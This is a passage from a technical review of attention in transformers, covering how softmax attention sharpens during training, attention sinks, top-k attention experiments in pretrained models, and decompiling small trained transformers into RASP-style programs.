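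In Tarzanagh and colleagues' experiments, the length of p levelled off under plain gradient descent. It grew faster with normalised gradient descent, which divides each update by the size of the gradient. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves that with normalised updates the weights grow linearly with the number of steps and the leakage shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that tokens are nearly perpendicular to one another and that all but one token per input are equally useful. The result is relevant to transformers because Adam, their usual optimiser, also rescales its updates. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, normalised gradient descent trained about as fast as Adam.

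### When the loss has a finite target

The loss function affects how far this process goes. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) reduces attention to a list of scores and a matrix of values, both freely trainable. Many solutions fit the task equally well, including one that averages over all positions, but training with the logistic loss still moves all the weight to one position. A position that starts slightly ahead gets more weight, so its value improves faster, which increases its weight further.

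With a squared-error loss, the model can match its target exactly. The gradient then vanishes before one position has all the attention weight, so attention hardens only partly. Varre and colleagues found similar behaviour when the model had to match a probability distribution, and the effect was weaker than in classification. Language modelling resembles this case in that several words can often follow the same text, and the best prediction gives each its proper probability. Training may still enlarge some model weights indefinitely. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* describes a result for linear models in which the score differences among possible next tokens settle, while the weights keep growing in the direction that separates these tokens from those that never follow.

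Attention can still harden under squared error. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) gave a model a list of random vectors and a query that correlates with only one of them. The model has to find that match and return the vector after it. In a simplified attention model, they observed the weights growing while attention concentrated on the match. They proved that the weights grow logarithmically in the max-margin direction, provided that the training loss reaches zero and some technical conditions hold. Only a perfectly sharp selection can bring the loss to zero in this task, because a blurred average always leaves some error, whereas in Varre and colleagues' regression task the values could adapt to a blurred average.

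These proofs all concern highly simplified models. Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a full vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs. The attention of its classification token gradually narrowed to fewer image patches as the query and key weights of the last layer grew. This agrees with the theory, but it is only one model, and something else could have caused both trends.

### Weight decay

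Most language-model training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose the optimiser's updates have length ηu and are perpendicular to the weights w, where η is the learning rate, and weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm gains η²u² per step and loses about 2ηλ‖w‖², so growth stops when

‖w‖ = u·√(η/(2λ)).

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) calls this steady state rotational equilibrium because the weights keep changing direction after their norm has settled. Merrill and colleagues' proof, however, requires the weights to have a fixed direction.

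Merrill and colleagues tested weight decay by training small models for one epoch. They concluded that norms probably still grow at λ = 0.01, a common default at the time, though they placed the threshold between 0.001 and 0.01. At λ = 0.01 and a typical learning rate of 0.001, a norm takes on the order of 50,000 steps to approach equilibrium, much longer than their runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 at the same learning rate makes the equilibrium norm about three times smaller, and the norm approaches it about ten times sooner.

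A direct measurement contradicts the picture of steady growth. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tracked the query, key and value matrices in all 32 layers of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Their norms rose quickly while the learning rate was rising and then shrank as it fell. They kept growing only without weight decay. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) likewise found no clear relation between parameter norms and the amount of pretraining. (The "saturation" in its title means diminishing returns.)

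### Entropy collapse

Engineers also have a reason to stop attention from becoming too sharp. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the average entropy of attention in models for images, speech, translation and text. Very low entropy tended to accompany an unstable or diverging loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image model, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

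One experiment multiplied all attention scores in an image model by 10 partway through training to test whether low entropy can cause instability. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, made training unstable. When the change was made at epoch 50 instead, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one trained without it. So a sudden hardening of attention can cause instability, at least early in training, but the experiment provides little evidence about attention that hardens gradually.

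They also proved that the lowest possible entropy over T positions shrinks roughly like Tσe^(−σ), where σ measures the largest scores that the weights and inputs allow. Sharp attention therefore requires large scores, but large scores don't guarantee it. Their remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and multiplies the result by a single learned number. Training an image classifier diverged under seven of eight hyperparameter settings with the original method, but succeeded under all eight with the remedy.

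Later work suggests that low entropy is not harmful in itself. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) found nearly zero entropy even in a normal training run, where each position attended almost entirely to itself. Training crashed when the attention matrix was both sparse and low-rank, which happens, for example, when all queries select the same few positions. Hong and Lee, in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, trace entropy collapse to how softmax responds to the variance of the scores. Stable training therefore requires avoiding certain kinds of extreme attention, but many heads can still be nearly hard.

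### Query-key normalisation

A common safeguard is query-key normalisation, or QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before computing the scores. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao et al., 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. The usual version scales each d-dimensional vector to length √d, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Without the gains, the attention score is √d times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so with d = 128 it cannot exceed about 11.3.

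That is enough for fairly hard attention over short texts. If one key points in exactly the same direction as the query and all others are perpendicular to it, the matching position gets a weight of 0.99 among 1,000 positions, but only 0.45 among 100,000. The gains can raise this ceiling. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) shows that the maximum score in one such model rises more and more slowly, then levels off, and attributes the rise to the gains.

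QK-Norm also stops weight growth from saturating attention, because larger query and key matrices hardly change the scores. Only the gains can sharpen attention overall, and they are the same for every token. Tao and colleagues point out that in ordinary attention, a longer query sharpens its whole row of weights, while a longer key strengthens one token's effect on every query's scores. When they shuffled key lengths between sequences in a 190-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.188 with ordinary attention but by only 0.00012 with QK-Norm.

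Giving up this freedom seems to do little harm. The 7-billion-parameter models with and without QK-Norm had almost the same loss. However, the QK-Norm model's attention distinguished less between relevant and irrelevant text, with a ratio of 0.238 against 0.272 for the model without it when the prompt contained one relevant passage.

### Capped scores and recent training runs

Developers can also cap the scores. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced QK-Clip, which does this, and reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. According to Kimi's page, the method checks the largest score after each training step. If that score exceeds a threshold t, the method shrinks the query and key weights so that the scores are multiplied by t divided by that maximum. With a threshold of 100, a head whose largest score is 250 has its scores multiplied by 0.4.

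Capping attention scores at 100 prevents runaway growth, but attention can still saturate well below that cap. Even among a million positions, the top position gets a weight of 0.99 if its score exceeds the others by 18.4.

The need for such a cap shows that scores can grow a lot in large runs. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier reports of a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score rises steadily, often almost linearly, and attention becomes too sharp. The paper's small model, which normalised queries and keys, did not have this problem.

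The growth need not continue after pretraining. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 26 to 28 heads above 100. During fine-tuning, the maximum stayed within 1 per cent of that value, and the norms of the query and key weights barely changed. The heads with the largest scores sent most of their attention to a fixed position, often the first token.

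Nobody appears to have repeated Merrill and colleagues' saturation measurement on a recent large language model. The newer studies record maximum scores, entropies and weight norms, none of which determines whether a head is saturated. A maximum score of 4,800 does not determine the gap between the highest score and the others, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 would also be a poor test for models with QK-Norm, because most of the effect on the scores would come from the gains. A more useful experiment would scale up only the attention scores and check whether the model's predictions change.

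## How concentrated attention is in pretrained language models

Engineers have often measured how concentrated attention is in pretrained models, mostly because a model that needs only a few positions at a time can run faster and use less memory. They find that a small share of positions usually holds most of a head's attention weight. But much of that weight often goes to the first token, which adds little to the output. The models also still rely on differences among the weights at the other positions.

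### Entropy and weight shares

Most of these studies give entropy in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective support, the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) examined Meta's Llama-3-8B on 50 Wikipedia samples of 4,000 tokens each. For the last token of each sample, the researchers counted how many positions each head needed to reach 75 per cent of its attention weight. Heads needed only a small number, especially in deeper layers, while the first layer spread its weight most widely. Attention entropy, measured on 50 samples of 1,000 tokens, was low in every layer and dropped markedly after the first.

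The 75 per cent count doesn't measure how a head distributes the rest of its weight. If a head gives one position 75 per cent and spreads the remainder over the other 3,999, its count is one, even though a quarter of its output is a broad average.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, with copies that had heads or neurons removed. In the intact model, the average entropy was 2.01 nats, the effective support was 11.4 positions, and the first token received 42 per cent of the weight. An entropy of 2.01 nats corresponds to an effective support of only e^2.01, or about 7.5 positions. The 11.4 is probably an average of the heads' own effective supports, which a few diffuse heads can pull up. For example, two heads with supports of 1 and 20 have an average support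 of 10.5, but their mean entropy corresponds to a support of only 4.5. The 42 per cent is also an average, so it could mean that every head gives the first token 42 per cent of its weight, or that 42 per cent of the heads give it all their weight and the rest give it none.

Heads can also change what they attend to while these averages barely change. One of the damaged copies had lost 30 per cent of its feed-forward neurons, but its average entropy was only 0.17 nats higher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, and accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent. Two heads that normally copy the right name put 65 and 60 per cent of their attention on the wrong one.

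### Training on longer texts

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens. Models trained on longer sequences had more near-zero attention weights and lower attention entropy, whatever the length of the test texts. Entropy is the better evidence because weights can be near zero even when attention is spread evenly. One of the thresholds for "near-zero" was 0.001, and an even spread over 8,192 positions gives each a weight of only 0.00012, so every weight would count as near-zero.

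All the runs used the same amount of computation, so the models with longer sequences took fewer training steps, and extra steps cannot explain their sharper attention. Leakage is a more likely reason, because in a longer text a head needs a larger gap to keep the same weight on the positions it selects.

Models with sharper attention did not always predict better. Muhtar and colleagues found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, improved from 18.5 with training sequences of 256 tokens to 14.5 with 2,048, then worsened to 16.3 with 8,192.

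### Differences between heads

Heads in the same model differ greatly in concentration. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts of 8,000 tokens. Outside the first layer, which was again very diffuse, the 1,024 positions to which one head gave the most weight usually held most of the other heads' weight as well. The heads ranked positions similarly and differed mainly in how far down the ranking they spread their weight. Some of this overlap is expected, because 1,024 positions are an eighth of the text and heads that all favour the first token overlap for that reason alone.

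*From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into two groups. In rigid heads, entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout a text, which means that one position has more than 99.9999 per cent of the weight. In dynamic heads, entropy varies with the query. The same head can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so no fixed list of rigid heads would be correct for every input.

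The near-zero entropies of rigid heads may not hold for the model's actual attention rows, because Xu and colleagues classify heads with a compressed version of attention. They cut the text into segments, take the largest and smallest value of each coordinate among a segment's queries and keys, and compute attention between these composite vectors. This tends to produce larger scores than any real token has, and the published algorithm also leaves out the usual division by √d. Both make the softmax sharper. If rigid heads were this sharp on real tokens, hardening them would change almost nothing.

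The most concentrated heads are not necessarily the most useful. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose attention entropy was consistently low or high across 11 tasks. The low-entropy heads mostly attended to the first token or to nearby ones. The high-entropy heads spread their weight over relevant tokens throughout the text, and disabling them hurt performance most. The same team also trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch, and its attention generally sharpened during training, as measured by falling entropy.

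Concentrated heads seem to be enough for simple retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, 2025) studied hybrid models, in which most layers use a recurrent mechanism and only some use attention. When they kept only the 5 of 32 heads with the lowest entropy in Jamba-Mini-1.6, the model could still find a sentence hidden in a long text almost perfectly, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by six points. Removing all attention lowered the MMLU score by about 42 points.

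Many heads may not need to respond to the input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced the attention of some heads with a fixed pattern, the average of their softmax weights, and continued training. Perplexity rose by about 0.18 per cent with a quarter of the heads replaced, 0.66 per cent with half and 2.65 per cent with three quarters. A head with a fixed pattern has only one route for each input length, like the heads in a compiled C-RASP program, so it adds no branches. The experiment doesn't show that the original heads were static, because the rest of the model could adapt during the continued training. For the same training time, removing heads gave lower perplexity than giving them fixed patterns.

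### Attention sinks

Many heads give the most weight to the first token, even when that token is irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). That study measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token, averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The share was often more than half in every layer except the bottom two.

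Part of the explanation is that a head's weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The model then comes to depend on the sink as a large term in the softmax denominator. If the first token holds 60 per cent of the weight, deleting it to save memory makes all the other weights 2.5 times larger. The 2023 study gives this increase as the reason that removing the initial tokens badly damages a model's predictions.

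The causal mask makes the first token a convenient place for this weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The first token's vector therefore never takes in information from the rest of the text.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes how heads produce the pattern. The first token's key is shorter than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its scores are still high. Its value vector is also short, so the head can give the token a lot of weight without adding much to the output. In effect, the key acts as a constant bias in the softmax. This can happen even when the first token is not a special beginning-of-sequence marker. The paper also reports that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer, as expected from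 the dispersion discussed earlier.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing, where too much blending over many layers makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the other vectors almost unchanged.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested part of this account in four pretrained models, including LLaMA3-8B. In most heads, making attention more uniform did make the token vectors more similar. But a head could also avoid mixing if every token attended only to itself. They call this pattern diagonal attention and found that it was also common. They prove that in many settings a sink requires smaller weights than diagonal attention does. Weight decay would therefore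 favour sinks, which may be why they are more common.

These accounts are compatible, since some describe how a sink works and others describe what it is useful for. All of them imply that high concentration can be misleading. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 other positions. Its entropy is 0.79 nats and its effective support is 2.2 positions, so it looks almost hard. But if the first token's value is close to zero, the head's output is roughly one tenth of the average value at the other 100 positions. Hardening this head would give the first token all the weight and reduce its output to nearly zero. The effect on the model would depend on whether later layers use that average.

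One can correct for this by removing the sink, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, and recomputing the entropy. In the example, this raises the effective support from 2.2 to 100.

### Whether a sink is a default branch

When a head in a Tracr-compiled model selects nothing else, its weight goes to the beginning-of-sequence token by default. Trained sinks resemble this default. Súkeník and colleagues call a head a hard attention switch if its output is zero for some of the tokens in a text. They prove that a head is such a switch if and only if it is a sink, under conditions they checked in pretrained models. Both definitions apply token by token, so a head can output zero for most of a text and still retrieve something at a few positions.

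They also show that the embeddings make it easy for a head to switch off by attending to the first token. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the first token's vector pointed away from every other token's vector in all the texts they sampled. A head can use that direction to score the first token above all the others, whatever the query is.

If a model starts every text with the same marker, the marker's key and value in each layer are constant, because the marker attends only to itself. A head that gives the marker all its weight therefore acts as one of the simplest possible branches, adding the same vector, usually close to zero, every time.

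The comparison with an if-statement fails when a sink holds only part of the weight, because the sink then reduces the head's output without switching it off. The theorem covers only tokens that attend entirely to the sink. In their measurements, however, Súkeník and colleagues count a head as a sink once the first token has at least 40 per cent of the weight, so up to 60 per cent can still go to other positions.

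A sink can also carry information. Súkeník and colleagues cite work showing that some token-counting tasks require one. The RASP histogram program is an example, since it reads the count from the marker's share of the weight. In such a head, the weight on the first token is the result of a calculation. Showing that a particular sink is a default branch would require evidence that its score is far above the others whenever it is the highest, and that the head then contributes almost nothing.

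### Keeping only the top keys

Interventions test more directly whether a model needs the positions with little weight. In top-k attention, each head keeps the k highest-scoring positions, discards the rest and applies the softmax to what is left. *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* (2021) reported that this could work in already trained models without retraining. (Developers also train some models with such selection from the start.)

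The Llama-3-8B researchers tried it on a set of standard multiple-choice tasks, with prompts of typically about 1,000 tokens. With 15 keys per head, all three Llama models in their first test scored as well as with full attention, and the most recent ones needed only 10. For longer texts, keeping 2 per cent of the context was generally enough to reach 95 per cent of the full model's performance. This also held on AlpacaEval, where another language model grades written answers.

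They also ran RULER, a collection of 13 long-text tasks scored from 0 to 100, on a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to long contexts:

| Keys kept | Score at 8,192 tokens | Score at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| 32 | 85.4 | 65.9 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 64.6 |
| All | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Keeping just two keys gives most of the full score. At the longer length, however, the scores are erratic. They fall from 73.6 with 128 keys to 58.5 with 8,192, although keeping more keys should bring the model closer to full attention. The good result with 128 keys may be partly luck.

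The number of keys required depends strongly on the task. The third column converts the reported percentages for a text of 100,000 tokens:

| Task | Share of keys needed for 95% of full performance | Keys in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden fact | 0.001% | 1 |
| Tracking variables | 0.11% | 110 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 230 |
| Finding several hidden facts | 0.27% | 270 |
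| Counting words | 8.87% | 8,870 |

Counting words needed by far the most keys, which makes sense because a count depends on every occurrence. Counting also separates saturated from unique-hard attention in theory. Tasks with higher attention entropy generally needed more keys (correlation 0.85).

The same did not hold for layers. Giving later layers a larger share of a fixed total number of keys improved scores, even though the first layer has the most diffuse attention. A head may spread its weight over many keys even if the model can perform well without most of them.

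The long-text method uses top-k attention only while the model generates its answer, and even then the model attends normally to the tokens it has just written. The whole prompt is processed with ordinary attention. The prompt's stored keys and values therefore come from an unmodified model, and errors have less chance to build up than if every token had passed through top-k attention.

### No adequate argmax test

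Nobody appears to have published an adequate direct test of hardening fidelity with hard or saturated attention in every head of a pretrained language model. Merrill and colleagues used a cosine measure to compare hidden vectors after scaling up all the weights, and no top-k experiment described here limits attention to one key throughout a model.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* mentions that a single key was enough to find a hidden fact in a text of one million tokens. Softmax gives a lone key a weight of 1, so each head used unique-hard attention over the prompt. But ordinary attention had already processed the prompt, and the task requires only copying one short fact.

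Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, come closer to a general test. They changed only the step that turns scores into weights in ten pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, on Wikipedia text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, keeping only the top half of each attention row in every layer raised perplexity by 0.13 per cent. Keeping the top quarter raised it by 0.83 per cent, and keeping the top 1 per cent, which is about 10 positions for a query halfway through a block, raised it by 90 per cent. With a 90 per cent increase, the probability the model gives to the actual next token roughly halves on average.

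*HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) found a similar threshold in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Phi 3.5 Mini. On a collection of essays, perplexity rose significantly only when the models kept fewer than 16 keys. Unique-hard attention keeps only one key, well below that threshold.

Zhu and colleagues also scaled the scores up to sharpen the weights or down to flatten them, choosing factors that changed the weights by about the same amount in each direction. Sharpening did less damage than flattening in seven of the ten models and more in two. This is mildly encouraging for hardening, but the sharpening moved the weights only slightly toward the saturated limit.

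### Graded weights and benchmark scores

Top-k attention differs from hard attention even when k is small, because the kept positions retain unequal weights. If the top two weights are 0.6 and 0.4, top-2 attention keeps them, while hard attention changes them to 1 and 0. Each choice of k positions can be read as a branch, but the output within that branch still depends on exponentials. Top-10 attention over 1,000 positions also has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible branches, compared with 1,000 for unique-hard attention.

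Models use these differences in weight. Zhu and colleagues kept the positions with above-average scores in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a time and gave them all the same weight. For each of the 28 layers, the loss was higher than with softmax weights on the same positions. This shows that knowing which positions a head keeps is not enough to predict what the model does, but it does not test saturated attention directly, because saturated attention would not average over half a row.

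Michalak and Abreu found a larger effect in RecurrentGemma-2B, another hybrid model, when it had to repeat a hidden sentence. While the model was answering, they removed the attention weight from every token outside that sentence. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 85.7 per cent when the sentence's tokens kept their original weights, but fell to 3.7 per cent when they all received the same weight, no better than when the model could not attend to the sentence at all. This is probably because equal weights produce the same blend of tokens at every step, which doesn't indicate which word comes next. Michalak and Abreu did not test selecting only the top-scoring token, which might have worked.

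Benchmark scores can also stay the same while a model's outputs change. On a multiple-choice question, the score changes only if a different option becomes the most likely, however much the probabilities shift. Limiting attention to about 10 keys preserved the Llama models' average scores on such tasks, while a similar limit nearly doubled Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity. The models and texts were different, so the comparison is loose. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) found the same contrast within one set of models. Replacing their attention matrices with fixed ones moderately lowered their scores on other language tasks but made them worse still at predicting masked words. The paper suggests this is because pretraining had specialised the models in predicting masked words, not because that task needs attention more.

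Zhu and colleagues also made attention discrete in a different way, by rounding every weight, relative to the largest in its row, to one of 21 powers of 2, from 1 down to about one millionth. Perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent in nine of the ten models and by 1.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, so the models need only rough ratios between weights. Once the power of 2 for each position is fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum with known coefficients, just as it is on a fixed route. Rounded attention therefore splits into finitely many cases, but a single row of 1,000 positions could have up to 21¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

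## Programs recovered from ordinary trained transformers

Whether a head's attention is concentrated or diffuse does not establish whether the head is carrying out a step of a program. A more direct test is to take a trained transformer and look for a short program that gives the same outputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small transformers trained by standard methods in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, by contrast, worked on weights that Tracr had compiled from a program.

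Huang and colleagues had a reason to expect short programs in some models but not in others. The 2023 paper that introduced RASP-L conjectured that if a short program solves a task, transformers trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones, which is called length generalisation. Altabaa and colleagues describe a later proof that supports this conjecture by showing that an idealised learner length-generalises on tasks that variants of C-RASP can express. This learner always picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. Neither the conjecture nor the proof shows that a model that generalises contains the short program.

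### Rewriting a transformer as a D-RASP program

D-RASP, the language Huang and colleagues designed for this purpose, keeps the softmax. A program starts with two variables at each position, token and pos. Each is a vector with a 1 in the place of the current token or position number and 0 everywhere else. If E and P are the model's embedding matrices for tokens and positions, the vector entering the first layer is E·token + P·pos. Multiplying out the attention score between positions i and j therefore gives four terms:

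- token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
- token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)
- pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
- pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)

Each matrix in brackets is a table that a person can read. The first has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount that one pair of tokens adds to the score.

In D-RASP, each term is a select operation. An aggregate operation adds the terms, applies the softmax and uses the resulting weights to average a variable. Averaging the `token` variable gives a weighted histogram of the tokens the head attended to. Feed-forward networks become element-wise operations, which work on one position at a time. Project operations turn variables into scores for the next token.

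The translation is exact only if layer normalisation is linear, which it normally isn't. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation in its denominator with trained constants and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. If it doesn't, the method fails for that model.

The exact program is far too long to read. With four heads per layer, each layer adds four copies of every existing variable, one for each head, and splitting the feed-forward network by input then doubles the total. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20 after one layer and to 20,000 after four. Attention scores involve pairs of variables, so the number of lines grows even faster, from 56 for a one-layer model to 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

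### Pruning and named primitives

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on every connection between components. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that is the same for all inputs and positions, so no information gets through. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. They prune whole components first, then finer connections among those that remain, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

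They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named primitives. Attention primitives include "k==q", which selects positions where the key variable equals the query variable, and "k==q−1", which can select the preceding position. For feed-forward networks, one primitive returns its input unchanged and another keeps only the largest entry. If no primitive preserves the predictions, the method pushes a matrix's entries toward zero and whole numbers, and a person interprets the result. For a feed-forward network, the person looks at sample inputs and outputs. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of project operations and 19 per cent of feed-forward operations.

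Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model's predictions on at least 90 per cent of random test inputs. This is fairly strict for tasks with long outputs, because one different token makes the whole input a mismatch, but on a task with a single answer the program can disagree with the model one time in ten and still count as successful.

### Which models could be decompiled

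Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best:

| | Tasks with length generalisation | Decompiled | Tasks without | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without length generalisation were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

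For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines:

a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)

logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))

prediction = softmax(logits1)

The empty selector makes the head attend equally to every position, so a1 contains the fraction of the string that each letter makes up. The second line turns these fractions into output scores, and the most frequent letter gets the highest score. A separate rule, omitted here, excludes special tokens. This is the uniform-averaging construction for majority, found in trained models.

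Some of the other successes provide no evidence about attention. Three of the nine formal languages, including the one consisting of the strings 10, 1010 and so on, have programs without attention, because the current symbol determines what may follow or the answer never changes. In the five failures among models that generalised, linearising layer normalisation changed too many predictions.

Whether a model generalises is also less closely linked to whether it can be decompiled when the random seed varies. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs more than once, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, two could be decompiled although none generalised.

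The test itself also accounts for part of the link. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if the model fails on long inputs, the program has to reproduce its mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest ones, and required a match only on short inputs. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not.

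### Copying with nearly hard attention

One model learned to copy a list of distinct numbers after a separator. Leaving out the rules for special tokens, the program recovered from it is:

s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q−1))

a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)

s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))

a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)

logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))

prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)

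The first two lines label each position with the token before it. The next two find the position whose label equals the current token and retrieve the token there. For the list 14, 23, 6, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| Label a1, the token before | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 |
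| Predicted next token | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | end |

At position 5 the current token is 14. The only earlier position with the label 14 is position 2, so the model outputs the 23 there. Interpretability researchers call this two-step lookup an induction head and have found it in many pretrained language models. A special rule makes the separator retrieve the first number, and the bias produces the end marker when there is nothing left to copy.

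This program uses primitives throughout, and Huang and colleagues multiply all primitive matrices by 10,000. This makes any gap between scores so large that the softmax weights for the lower scores underflow to zero, which in effect gives ordinary tokens unique-hard attention. The program still matched the original model on 94 per cent of inputs, slightly more than before the primitives were added. This is close to a direct test of whether hardening attention preserves the model's behaviour, although the model is tiny and the procedure also changed other parts of it.

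A recovered program describes one particular set of weights. In the task with no repeated pairs, two checkpoints from the same training run gave different programs, though both copied almost perfectly. In the earlier checkpoint, attention compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the two scores. In the later checkpoint, a feed-forward network first combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable.

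### Sorting with soft attention

The sorting model has one layer with one head. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. The recovered program is:

s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)

a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)

new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)

logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))

prediction = softmax(logits1)

A is a learned table that no primitive could replace. Its entries are highest where the key is slightly larger than the query and fall gradually for larger keys. When the current token is 4, the head attends most to 9, somewhat less to 10 and even less to 15, so its output, a1, is a blend of the three. The feed-forward network in the third line then turns this blend into a vector whose only large entry is for 9, and the model outputs 9.

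After 15, no larger number is left, so the scores are all similar and attention is diffuse. The feed-forward network has learned to output the end marker when it receives a diffuse blend. Hardening this head would probably not affect the choice of 9, because 9 already has the highest score. But after 15, it would put all the weight on whichever position scored slightly higher than the rest. If that position held a number, the model would probably output it instead of stopping. Huang and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their account of the program suggests that the model uses the diffuseness of its attention as information.

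A transformer can therefore follow a short program without saturated attention. In the sorting model, the feed-forward network makes the discrete choice, so any program branches are there rather than in the attention. However, the sorting program fits less well than the copying one, matching the model on 90 per cent of inputs, which is exactly the threshold.

Programs for balanced brackets show how soft attention weights can still implement an exact rule. Huang and colleagues trained models on brackets nested to a limited depth. For a maximum depth of four, the head attends equally to every token, and the feed-forward network allows another opening bracket as long as opening brackets outnumber closing ones by fewer than four. For a maximum depth of two, the head weights opening and closing brackets differently. After A opening and B closing brackets, their shares of the attention are proportional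 to uA and vB. Because u and v are constants for a given current token, the feed-forward network can still compute whether A equals B. Saturated attention would put all the weight on the bracket type with the higher score, and the comparison would fail.

Softmax has no finite set of cases when its inputs vary continuously. But when a score depends only on a pair of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, its exponential is one of finitely many constants, and the head computes weighted counts. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that D-RASP programs define exactly the same functions as C-RASP if they ignore positions, round their intermediate results and have only rational numbers as exponentials.

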